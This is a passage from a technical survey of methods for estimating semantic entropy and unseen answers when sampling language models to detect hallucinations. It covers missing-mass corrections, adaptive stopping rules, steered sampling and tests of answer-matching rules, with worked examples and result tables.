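In the penicillin example, the shares 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. An answer with a probability of 0.08 has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples. The samples probably missed other answers like it, so Bell's contribution to the entropy is multiplied by 1/0.57 = 1.77. The entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.42. Exact match again exaggerates the increase, with the entropy rising from 1.97 to 3.16.

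If every sample is a singleton, the estimated coverage is 0 and the formula breaks down. If there are no singletons, the formula leaves the observed shares unchanged, even when rare answers are missing. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) replaces the singleton ratio with a different estimate of the missing mass. It starts from a trial value m, multiplies the observed shares by 1 − m, and spreads m over an estimated number of unseen answers. It then calculates how much probability N samples from this reconstructed distribution would miss on average, and looks for the m that equals this average. For penicillin, this m is about 0.13 if one answer is unseen and 0.17 if two are, compared with the Good-Turing estimate of 0.2.

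In simulations with ten samples and eight kinds of distribution, this estimator had the lowest average error for every kind when there were more possible answers than samples. It can't remove all the bias, because no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution. Estimators with little bias also tend to vary more from one set of samples to the next, as Chao and Shen's did in these simulations.

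### Combining unseen answers with partial matches

The eigenvalue sum of Lin and colleagues contains no term for unseen answers, although it is sometimes listed with these estimators. With all-or-nothing matches it equals K, which is 4 for the penicillin groups. Partial similarity can make it lower or higher than K. If different answers have a similarity of 0.1 instead of 0, the sum for groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1 drops from 4 to 2.70. If all ten answers fall into one group but the entailment model gives each pair a similarity of 0.8, K is 1 and the sum is 1.22.

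The sum also depends on group sizes when answers in different groups are partly similar. With the same similarity of 0.1 between groups, a 7, 1, 1, 1 split gives 2.54 and a 3, 3, 2, 2 split gives 3.05, although K is 4 for both.

McCabe and colleagues define a hybrid count as the larger of the Good-Turing count and the eigenvalue sum. When all samples are singletons, the Good-Turing count is undefined and the hybrid count is the eigenvalue sum alone. They also use K divided by the hybrid count as the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula, which gives the ordinary Chao-Shen correction when the Good-Turing count is the larger.

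The exception makes the hybrid count drop sharply when the last repeated answer disappears. If one answer appears twice in ten samples and eight others appear once each, the hybrid count is at least 45. If all ten answers differ, it is 10 or less, so the most varied sample possible looks more certain than one with a repeat. This is a bigger risk with long responses or a strict matching rule, because more questions then produce ten different answers.

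### Ten samples judged against a hundred

Nobody knows the true answer distribution of a real model, so McCabe and colleagues used the semantic entropy of 100 samples, computed with token probabilities, as a stand-in. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. HotpotQA requires combining facts, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and BioASQ covers biomedicine. The fourth, POTATO, is their own set of 131 questions that call for one answer but have several right ones, such as "Name a continent on Earth". The request to name a piece by Beethoven has the most right answers, 722.

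These are mean squared errors, in squared nats, for estimates from ten samples on two of the models:

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B: raw | Chao-Shen | Hybrid | Mistral 7B: raw | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| POTATO | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| BioASQ | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

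The hybrid estimate had the lowest error for all twenty combinations of model and question set, but that error was still large. On BioASQ, the typical error for Llama fell from about 1.3 nats to 0.9. For scale, the raw entropy of ten samples cannot exceed 2.3 nats. The 100-sample stand-in is also imperfect because it misses some rare answers. McCabe and colleagues argue that it is good enough because each further batch of ten added little information well before the hundredth sample.

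Corrections can overshoot when a rare answer turns up early by luck. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.06. The rare answer appears in about one in ten sets of ten samples. If it appears once, the raw estimate is 0.33, and the Chao-Shen correction raises it to 0.53. Gemma 3 12B had three POTATO questions of this kind, which were enough to make the hybrid estimate too high on average for that model and question set.

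McCabe and colleagues then compared how well eleven measures detect wrong answers, leaving out POTATO. They ran simulated contests between pairs of measures, drawing each one's AUROC from its margin of error, and ranked the measures by their results. Some of the 95% intervals for the ranks are:

| Measure | Rank among eleven |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalue sum | 1 to 3 |
| Hybrid count | 1 to 4 |
| Hybrid entropy | 4 to 5 |
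| Raw count | 7 to 11 |
| Good-Turing count | 7 to 11 |
| Raw entropy | 7 to 11 |
| Chao-Shen entropy | 7 to 11 |
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | 7 to 11 |

Corrections based on singletons alone left the raw count and the raw entropy in the bottom group, and both moved up only when the eigenvalue sum was added. This is probably because many questions have answers that all fall into one group. For these questions, K and the Good-Turing count are both 1, and the raw and Chao-Shen entropies are both 0. The eigenvalue sum can still differ between them, for example 1.05 for one question and 1.5 for another, so it breaks the ties. This explanation is inferred from the formulas, since McCabe and colleagues did not test where the gain came from. It suggests that the hybrid count detects errors well mainly because it measures the similarity of the answers that were drawn, and less because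 it accounts for those that were not.

### Better counts and better detectors

A newer estimator separates the two goals even more clearly. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, propose SHADE, which starts from a modified Good-Turing coverage:

missing mass = (f₁/N)(1 − 2.08/N^0.7) + 4.1 f₂/N^1.7.

For the penicillin groups, this gives almost the same count as Good-Turing, 4.99. For exact match it gives 13.5 instead of 26.7, because with ten samples it puts less weight on singletons. SHADE combines this count with a second one that is computed, like the eigenvalue sum, from the similarities between answers, and gives the second more weight when the estimated coverage is low. It then adds (K − 1)/(2N), a standard correction for bias in entropy estimates that Pan and colleagues apply to a count (their text describes subtracting it, but their formula adds it). The result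 goes into a Chao-Shen formula, which produces the score for detecting errors.

They tested it with four models on five question sets, comparing each estimated count with the number of answers among 100 samples. The AUROC values below average four of the question sets and two ways of marking answers wrong:

| N | Mean error of raw count | Mean error of SHADE's count | AUROC: raw count | AUROC: SHADE |
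|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 0.6770 | 0.6935 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 0.7056 | 0.7090 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.01 | 0.7005 | 0.6939 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.05 | – | – |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.14 | – | – |

SHADE's count is more accurate than the raw count at every sample size, but at ten samples the raw count detects errors slightly better. The difference of 0.007 may well be noise, because the raw count's AUROC drops by 0.005 between eight samples and ten, where extra samples should help. Still, there is no sign at N = 10 that the more accurate count improves detection. A less accurate count can also detect errors well. With fifty samples, the eigenvalue sum has a mean error of 2.47 as a count, compared with 1.54 for the raw count, yet it shared the top rank in McCabe and colleagues' test of detection.

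Questions A and B show that a better estimate can make error detection worse. An error detector should rank A as more doubtful, because a calibrated model's best answer is right less often on A than on B. With ten samples, the raw entropy ranks them this way on average, but the true entropies are in the opposite order. The raw estimate's bias happens to help because it understates the effect of B's many rare answers, which raise the entropy but barely affect whether the best answer is right. A perfect correction would remove that advantage. Correcting the count can also give the wrong order, since the Good-Turing count is 4 for a typical draw from A, such as 3, 3, 2, 2, and 5.7 for a typical draw from B.

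Corrections don't change a ranking when they raise all scores by the same proportion, and they add noise when they depend on one or two singletons. When there are no singletons, the estimated missing mass is 0, even if the model could give other answers. For example, a model that gives its most common answer only 74% of the time still produces ten identical answers about one time in twenty.

This last limit is severe for some newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, between 39% and 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers had all their samples in one group. For GPT-5.4, hybrid entropy's AUROC was at most 0.011 higher than raw entropy's on any set. When the task was reading handwritten cheques, both scored 0.500, the same as guessing, while an entropy computed directly from graded similarities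 scored 0.774.

Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by embedding similarity, which can merge answers that share a topic but differ in the key fact. Some of the single groups may therefore contain different answers. That would explain why graded similarities did so much better, and it would mean that better matching would help more than any estimate of unseen answers.

Pan and colleagues define discrete semantic entropy as the plug-in entropy of the observed groups, and McCabe and colleagues also treat the two as one method. Yet Pan and colleagues' results list them separately, with an average AUROC at ten samples of 0.7049 for plug-in entropy and 0.6490 for discrete semantic entropy. They don't explain the gap, which is 0.087 at eight samples. The same formula applied to the same groups must give the same score, so the two rows must differ in the samples, the grouping, the code or some other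 undisclosed detail. This gap is much larger than the one between SHADE and the raw count, so small differences in Pan and colleagues' detection results deserve little weight.

### Measuring the missing probability directly

Someone who can see token probabilities can calculate the missing mass directly, by subtracting the total probability of the distinct sampled strings from 1, instead of inferring it from singletons. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, show that each string's probability must include the probability of stopping there. In their example, a model writes "vatican" with probability 0.8, then either stops, with probability 0.6, or continues to "vatican city". The answer "vatican" has a probability of 0.48 and "vatican city" has 0.32, which leaves 0.2 unobserved. Without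 the probability of stopping, "vatican" would be assigned the full 0.8, and "vatican city" would be counted twice.

The unobserved probability, used alone as an uncertainty score for Falcon 40B on TriviaQA, worked about as well as the entropy of the sampled strings. It maintained that performance with a single sample, where a count of distinct answers is always one and so can't be used to measure uncertainty.

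The follow-up, *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026), builds this quantity into entropy. In its example, the model must say whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial" for. Five samples give "george vi" in two spellings, "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". These strings have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other, with the same proportions between them. Semantic entropy is 1.55 bits in both scenarios because it rescales each total to 1.

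Evidential semantic entropy keeps the unobserved probability. It first lists the possible meanings, which here are George VI, Elizabeth II, another Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. The unobserved probability could belong to any of these five, so the method divides it equally among them. It also splits the probability of the vague answer "queen elizabeth" between the two Elizabeths. In the first scenario, George VI gets 0.5 + 0.2/5 = 0.54, and the entropy of the resulting distribution is 1.83 bits. In the second, where 0.6 is unobserved, the entropy is 2.20 bits.

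The method can also distinguish between questions whose samples all agree. Falcon 40B correctly answered a question about the term "albedo", but when asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, it answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. Semantic entropy was 0 for both questions, while evidential entropy was 0.28 for the correct answer and 0.47 for the wrong one.

Across forty combinations of ten models and four question sets, with five samples per question, evidential semantic entropy beat each of seven other methods significantly more often than not. The margins were modest. With Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, evidential semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.817 for semantic entropy and 0.811 for the discrete form. With the same model on Natural Questions, the unobserved probability alone did slightly better than evidential semantic entropy.

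Users who see only the model's text cannot use the method, and it suits only short answers. Any particular long sentence has a tiny probability, so almost everything counts as unobserved, including rewordings of answers already seen. Short answers can be affected in the same way, though less, because the method measures unseen strings, and an unseen string may have the same meaning as one already seen.

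Token probabilities can also help find the missing answers. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) do this in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*. They take a first answer, find the words that matter most to its meaning, and replace them with alternatives that have high probability under the model. The model then continues from the replacement. These answers are not random draws, so they have to be weighted to allow for how they were found. Counting them without weights would overstate how varied the model's answers are.

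### How far ten samples can reach

With text alone, a sample contains some information about the near future and very little about the distant future. In 1956, Good and Toulmin gave a formula for the number of new answers in a further t × N samples:

new answers ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + ...

For the penicillin groups, f₁ = 2, f₂ = 1 and f₆ = 1. The formula predicts 0.73 new answers in the next five samples, which is reasonable, but it predicts 0 in the next ten and −64 in the next twenty. When t exceeds 1, its powers grow quickly, so the six Fleming answers dominate the result even though they provide almost no information about rare answers.

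*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) deals with later, smoothed versions that damp these terms, which allows predictions further ahead. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) reports that the error can be made to vanish as N grows if t grows more slowly than log N, and that otherwise no method can achieve this for all distributions. It also reports that, for a fixed t above 1, the squared error shrinks at best as N^(−2/(t+1)), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the squared error therefore takes about four times the data when predicting three times as many further samples as were drawn, and about 32 times the data when predicting nine times as many.

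The total number of possible answers is even harder to estimate. McCabe and Huang cite a result that reliably estimating a total of S answers requires at least about S/log S samples, so the limit for ten samples is about 35 answers. These are worst-case results, and in tests on species data, Schmitz and Rahmann found methods that extrapolated accurately to ten times the observed sample.

Going further requires an assumption about the rare answers. Eriksson assumes that their probabilities follow a power law, estimates its exponent as the number of singletons, f₁, divided by K, and predicts K((1 + t)^(f₁/K) − 1) new answers. For penicillin, the exponent is 2/4 = 0.5, and the formula predicts 8.6 new answers from ninety more samples. With exact match, the exponent is 7/8 and the prediction is 52. But we cannot rule out from the ten samples alone that the model has only four answers to give,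 in which case more samples would produce no new ones.

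## Deciding how many samples to draw for each question

Ten samples per question are mostly unnecessary when the model always gives the same answer, and may be too few when it gives many different ones. Adaptive methods check after each sample whether to draw another. In related work, *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applied adaptive stopping to model evaluations that normally run each test item ten times. It removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and left the overall conclusions equivalent.

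### Stopping when the entropy estimate is precise

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat the entropy of the answer distribution as an unknown number and update a belief about it after each sample:

1. Suppose that the model has S possible answers. The belief about their probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over shares that add up to 1. After c_j samples in answer group j, it becomes Dirichlet(α + c_1, ..., α + c_S), where α sets the strength of the initial belief.
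2. The method rules out probabilities that contradict the model's token probabilities. If the distinct strings sampled from one group have a total probability of 0.6, that group must have a probability of at least 0.6.
3. Since S is unknown, the method averages over its possible values, weighted by how often each occurred in a set of training questions.
4. This gives a mean and a variance for the entropy. Sampling continues until the variance falls below a chosen threshold, and the mean is the final estimate. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

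The second step matters more than it seems. Suppose that only two answers are possible, α = 1, and there are no token probabilities. After ten identical answers, the estimated entropy is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.16. After a 5–5 split, it is 0.65 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, because entropy changes slowly near its maximum and quickly near zero. The rule would therefore stop sampling sooner on the split question than on the unanimous one, when a developer wants the opposite. Token probabilities correct this. If the string "Paris" alone has a probability of 0.95, the entropy can't exceed 0.20, and one sample may be enough.

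Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four question sets. For each combination, they drew 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions, used 200 of the questions to learn how S varies, and tested on the other 800. With two samples per question, the Bayesian estimate had an average AUROC of 0.749 across the twelve combinations, compared with 0.677 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765. Discrete semantic entropy can take only two values when there are two samples, so much of the Bayesian estimate's advantage there probably comes from using token probabilities to break ties.

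The method matched the performance of earlier semantic entropy estimates with 41% fewer generations on average. Ciosek and colleagues later reported a 47% reduction in the journal version. Both figures include the effects of a better estimator and of varying N.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, use a similar belief and stopping rule, but need no training questions. They guess S from the first answer's perplexity, which measures how many options the model was choosing between at each token, and they give more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. They also look for new answers by replacing an important token with one of three likely alternatives, using Aichberger and colleagues' method. An answer found this way adds only the model's probability for the replacement token to its group's count, instead of 1.

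Across three models and four question sets, the method had an average AUROC of 0.80 with an average of two samples per question. Plain semantic entropy needed five samples per question to reach the same average. With an average budget of five samples, sampling stopped after one or two for many CoQA questions, while SimpleQA questions mostly used close to five.

They also removed parts of the method, using Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

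| Version | AUROC, average of 2 samples | AUROC, average of 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| Variable N, no token replacement | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| Bayesian estimate, fixed N | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Plain semantic entropy, fixed N | 0.759 | 0.866 |

It is unclear whether the fixed-N Bayesian version replaced tokens. If it did, varying N added 0.057 with two samples and 0.028 with five. If it didn't, the gains were only 0.025 and 0.007.

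The grading also favours measures of variation. Sun and colleagues sampled three answers per question and marked the question as a hallucination if any of them contradicted the reference. A question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time would be marked as a hallucination 66% of the time. Their AUROC values are therefore not comparable with those from experiments that graded a single answer.

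### Stopping when new samples reveal little

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* instead aims to produce a set of answers that probably includes the right one. Since the right answer may not be among the samples, the set can also contain the label "everything else", which stands for every answer not drawn. A set with this label is safe but nearly useless, so the method is designed to avoid it.

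The method does not wait until the missing mass is low. It stops when another sample would barely reduce it. If answer i has probability p_i, the expected fall from one more sample after N is

Σ p_i² (1 − p_i)^N ≈ 2f₂/N²,

where f₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. For the penicillin groups this is 2/100 = 0.02, compared with an estimated missing mass of 0.2. (Here too, the printed algorithm reverses the inequality, while the theorem has it right.)

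Questions A and B show how much this differs from waiting for a low missing mass. After ten samples, A's four equally likely answers have an expected missing mass of 0.06, and the next sample should reduce it by 0.014. B still has an expected missing mass of 0.27, but the next sample should reduce it by only 0.003, because each rare answer has a probability of 0.01. A rule with a threshold between 0.003 and 0.014 would therefore continue sampling A and stop sampling B. This is a sensible way to allocate a limited number of samples, but it means that a small N can result from either an easy question or one whose remaining answers are too rare to find quickly.

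After sampling, the method decides which answers to include. Each sampled answer gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass. The method calculates the score of the right answer for a set of calibration questions, then uses roughly the (1 − α) quantile of these scores as a cut-off. For a new question, the set contains everything that scores at or below the cut-off. The guarantee is

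P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from one source. The developer must also choose the stopping threshold on separate questions. The guarantee doesn't require a calibrated model or accurate estimates of the missing mass. But it holds only on average over questions, so coverage can be much lower for one type of question than for another. It may also fail if users' questions differ in kind from the calibration questions. In addition, "everything else" counts as containing the right answer whenever the model hasn't produced it.

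Methods are therefore best compared by how often their sets include the label at a given coverage. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, 16% of the sets included it at 95% coverage. Two earlier conformal methods, extended to use the same label, included it in 61% and 70% of sets with the same average number of samples.

A test with GPT-4o on SimpleQA measured the effect of varying N separately. At 60% coverage, the label appeared in 16% of sets with a fixed N and 11% with a variable N. The new scoring rule reduced this to 4%, but raised the average number of sampled answers per set from 1.2 to 3.5. At 80% coverage, the label appeared in 48%, 41% and 40% of sets, respectively, with standard deviations of about ten percentage points, so the benefit at that coverage is uncertain.

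### Steering the model toward new answers

Another way to save samples is to make repeated answers less likely. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, do this at every token. They add each candidate token to the unfinished answer and use an entailment model, which they trained to handle incomplete sentences, to measure its similarity to each earlier answer. They then lower the candidate's score:

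new log-score = log p(token) − λ × (similarity to the most similar earlier answer).

A larger λ steers sampling more strongly toward new answers. In one example, Llama 3 8B was asked to name a way to measure the Hubble constant. Eight ordinary samples contained two methods, so K = 2 and the diversity score was 0.75. With the same model and question, eight steered samples fell into seven groups, which lowered the score to 0.125. One of the five new groups was a valid third method, based on the cosmic microwave background, and the other four were nonsense.

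To correct for the steering, Park and Cho weight each answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the steered one. They divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, then add up the results within each answer group to estimate that group's probability. They then calculate the entropy, with an adjustment that uses the answers' log-probabilities to reduce noise.

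Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and steering makes them equally likely. Ten steered samples might split five and five. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the groups' totals are 9 and 1, and the estimated probabilities return to 0.9 and 0.1. But K is 2 whatever the weights are, while the expected count for ten ordinary samples is 1.65. Putting the reweighted probabilities into the expected-count formula gives 1.65 in this case, but in general it would leave out any answers that didn't appear in the steered samples.

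Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. In this example, the ten samples are equivalent to about six independent ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Park and Cho report that the effective sample size stayed above 40% of the actual number of samples in their experiments, so sixteen steered samples were equivalent to more than six independent ones.

They tested four models on four question sets with sixteen samples per question, and applied the same entropy calculation to every sampling method. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3 8B:

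| Questions | Ordinary sampling | Token replacement (Aichberger and colleagues) | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Most of these values have a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04 across subsets of 200 questions. The advantage over ordinary sampling is fairly clear on CoQA, but several of the differences between the two diversity methods could be noise.

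### How a stopping rule changes the count

Adaptive stopping creates a different problem, even when every sample is an ordinary draw. If sampling stops as soon as any answer repeats, every sample except the last gives a new answer, so K always equals N − 1 and the diversity score always equals 1/N. A completely certain model stops at N = 2 with a score of 0.5, the highest possible under this rule.

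For question A, with four equally likely answers, sampling can stop at four points:

| N at stopping | Probability | K | Diversity score | Good-Turing missing mass | True missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 28.1% | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 9.4% | 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

A quarter of the time, the guessing model gets the same score as a model that is certain of its answer. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass rises as the true missing mass falls. When sampling stops, the most common answer's share of the samples averages 0.68, although each answer has a probability of 0.25.

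More careful rules can also distort K/N. In self-consistency, a model reasons through a problem several times and submits the most common final answer. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, stop once the leading answer is the model's most likely one with a chosen probability, 1 − δ. If there are only two answers, with known probabilities p and 1 − p, the leader must be ahead by at least

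ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up.

At 95% confidence, a question needs two samples when p = 0.9 and four when p = 0.7. If all samples agree, sampling stops at N = 2 with a diversity score of 0.5 for the first question and at N = 4 with a score of 0.75 for the second, so the less certain question gets the higher score.

When there are more than two answers, Huang and colleagues' stopping rule uses only the counts of the two most common answers and the combined count of the rest. They prove that as the required confidence approaches 100%, this rule stops as quickly as one that uses every count. They don't need to know how many different answers make up the rest, because their aim is to find the most common answer, which may still be wrong.

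To compare questions, a researcher can draw a first batch of the same size for every question before applying the stopping rule, and report K for that batch. If the batches differ in size for reasons unrelated to the answers, such as failed calls, the researcher can rarefy them to a common N. Rarefying does not remove the bias that a stopping rule introduces. For question A, rarefying the stopped samples to two gives an average of 1.57 distinct answers, while two samples drawn without a stopping rule have an expected count of 1.75.

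The Good-Turing estimate also needs a batch whose size was fixed in advance. Someone with token probabilities can instead calculate the unobserved probability directly, which gives a correct value for the sampled strings wherever sampling stops. Ciosek and colleagues' entropy estimate also works, because a stopping rule that depends only on the data already collected doesn't change the Bayesian posterior. With few samples, though, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. In every case, the results should include the stopping rule and N for each question.

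### The cost of sampling and comparing

Each sample requires a full generation by the model, so a fixed N takes roughly N times the compute of answering once, or N + 1 times if the system generates its final answer separately. Adaptive stopping reduces the number of generations but can increase the waiting time, because checking after every sample means generating them one at a time, whereas ten independent samples can run at once. Drawing samples in small batches and checking after each batch is a compromise.

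Comparing answers costs little under exact match, which needs only one pass through the list. Rules that compare pairs may need N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, and mutual entailment runs the model twice for each:

| N | Pairs, worst case | Entailment checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

Comparing each new answer only with the first member of each group saves no comparisons when all the answers differ, and adaptive methods often draw the most samples for those questions. If half the questions get two samples and the other half get 18, the average is the same as drawing ten for every question, but the average number of pairs per question rises from 45 to 77.

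Entailment models are usually far smaller than the model that writes the answers, and Sun and colleagues describe all computation beyond generation as negligible in their tests. Steering takes more computation because it compares unfinished answers at every token. For sixteen answers of twenty tokens each, with ten candidates per token, it would score 24,000 pairs, compared with at most 120 for grouping the finished answers. It also has to generate the answers one at a time. Park and Cho accept these drawbacks for better estimates and suggest steering answers in batches as future work.

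## Tests of matching rules

One way to test a matching rule is to compare its decisions with those of people who read the same answers. Another is to use the rule in an uncertainty score and see how well the score predicts errors. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on the other, because a rule can often disagree with people without changing how the questions rank by uncertainty.

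### Agreement with people about reference answers

To train and test BEM, their answer-equivalence model, Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 human ratings of answer pairs. They took several question-answering systems' answers to SQuAD questions and discarded every answer that matched a reference exactly. Raters first decided whether an answer was completely different from the reference and, if it wasn't, whether it could replace the reference. When several people rated the same pair, two random ratings agreed 92% of the time, which roughly indicates the best agreement a rule could reach.

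| Rule | Agreement with raters, test pairs |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| BERTScore (compares the embeddings of individual words) | 70.3% |
| Token F1 of at least 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token F1, threshold tuned on the training pairs | 82.9% |
| BEM, made symmetric | 84.6% |
| BEM | 89.7% |

The set contains no exact matches, so exact match rejects every pair and is wrong on the 45% that raters accepted. The accepted share was 39% for answers from BiDAF, the weakest of three systems, and 59% for answers from Luke, the strongest. A better system's mismatches are more often differences in wording, so exact match probably becomes a worse rule as models improve.

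The tuned F1 threshold was only 0.2. At that threshold, one shared word is usually enough to match two short answers, and in the penicillin example it would put Alexander Graham Bell in Fleming's group. Such a low threshold probably works on SQuAD because both answers are excerpts from one passage, so a shared word usually means that the excerpts overlap. Dates guessed from memory can share words without that connection. Bulian and colleagues also found a similar mix of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs across the range of F1 scores above zero, so a higher score was little evidence that two answers were equivalent.

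BEM makes little use of the question. On answers from one system, its judgments matched those of raters 89.3% of the time when it was given only the two answers and 90.7% when it was also given the question. Adding the passage lowered agreement to 89.5%.

BEM did much worse on a different kind of question. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, used ROPES, a collection of questions about causes and effects in short described situations. They had a language model answer 1,688 of these questions, marked the answers by hand, and counted how often each rule disagreed with their marks:

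| Rule | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 of at least 0.5 | 51 | 97.0% |
| Token F1 of at least 0.7 | 100 | 94.1% |
| Exact match | 102 | 94.0% |
| Token F1 of at least 0.3 | 303 | 82.0% |
| BEM | 702 | 58.4% |

These percentages can't be compared with those for SQuAD, because this set includes answers that match the reference exactly. But the order has reversed, and the model that agreed best with people on SQuAD is now last. BEM accepted "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" and "planet B" for "planet A". These pairs resemble the guesses of an uncertain model, which tend to be the same type of answer as the right one. If a model alternated between "more" and "less", matching with BEM would give a K of 1, the lowest possible count.

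Li, Mondal and colleagues built a much smaller judge, a logistic regression whose inputs are the words of the question and of the two answers being compared, plus F1, precision and recall. They trained it partly on examples that follow rules adapted from quiz competitions. Under one rule, "Alexander Fleming" is accepted when the reference is "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming", because the shorter answer still contains what the question asks for. The judge is smaller than a megabyte and marked about 10,000 answers in 14 seconds, compared with ten minutes for a BERT model on a graphics processor.

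They also tried the rules on 371 disputed answers from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the final ruling had overturned the first. Their judge agreed with the final ruling 36.4% of the time, exact match 31.5%, and a BERT model trained on Bulian and colleagues' ratings 27.5%. All three did worse than a rule that accepts every answer would have, since 68.5% of the answers were finally ruled correct. Experts had misjudged these answers at first, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary answers. They do show how much knowledge judging a match can require, as when a contestant says "endoscope" and the reference is "laparoscope".

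General-purpose language models have that kind of knowledge. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rate how consistent each answer was with the reference, and checked 99 of its ratings by hand for each question set. They judged the ratings correct for 98.0% of the checked answers on TriviaQA, 95.9% on Natural Questions and 90.9% on CoQA. The model's knowledge also caused an error. For a question about when standing for the national anthem became law, the reference answer was a date in 1942. GPT-3.5 gave full marks to an answer that no federal law requires it, apparently because it rated whether the answer was true instead of whether it matched the reference.

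### Comparing two samples

In all these tests, graders compare an answer with a reference that they treat as right. Counting distinct answers requires comparing samples with each other, so the results may not carry over to this task.

The first difficulty is that Bulian and colleagues' labels depend on which answer is the reference, while two samples have no natural order. When they made BEM symmetric, its agreement with raters fell from 89.7% to 84.6%, and its lead over tuned F1 shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 1.6. They don't explain how they made it symmetric. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because no symmetric rule can agree with labels that change when the answers are swapped. Measuring how well BEM groups samples would require collecting labels that don't depend on order.

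Two samples can also both be wrong. If three of ten samples give the right answer, then of the 45 possible pairs, 3 have two right answers, 21 have one right and one wrong, and 21 have two wrong. Nearly half of the decisions therefore compare two wrong answers, which never happens when grading against a correct reference. Whether "Howard Florey" matches "Ernst Chain" makes no difference to a grader looking for Fleming, but it changes K.

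### Agreement on sampled answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment grouping directly on answers sampled from OPT with 13 billion parameters. They labelled 300 samples from each question set by hand for whether the answers meant the same. The entailment test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% according to the paper's appendix).

Kuhn and colleagues don't report how many of the labelled answers really did match, so it is hard to judge how good these figures are. With the 30-billion-parameter model, their method found an average of about 1.36 groups per CoQA question. If each extra group contained only one answer out of ten, about 93% of all pairs had the same meaning, and a rule that always answered "same" would be right that often. They may have labelled a more varied selection, but 95.5% could be only a small improvement on that rule.

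A small error rate per comparison can also make many counts wrong. Suppose that ten answers all have the same meaning and the software compares each new one with the first. If each comparison has an independent 4.5% chance of a false split, all nine are right only 66% of the time (0.955⁹), so a third of these questions get a count of at least 2. At the TriviaQA error rate of 7.3%, half of them do. This calculation overstates the effect, because it gives an average count of about 1.34 for CoQA questions with a single meaning, while the observed average for correctly answered questions was 1.27, including any real differences between answers. Some of the errors must therefore be false merges or be concentrated in a few questions.

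McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods on POTATO, their set of questions with more than one right answer. They drew 100 responses to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and one person grouped the responses by meaning. Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs that the method and the person both put in the same group or both put in different groups. Normalised mutual information measures how well one grouping predicts the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

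| Grouping method | Pairwise agreement, several meanings | Mutual information, several meanings | Pairwise agreement, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
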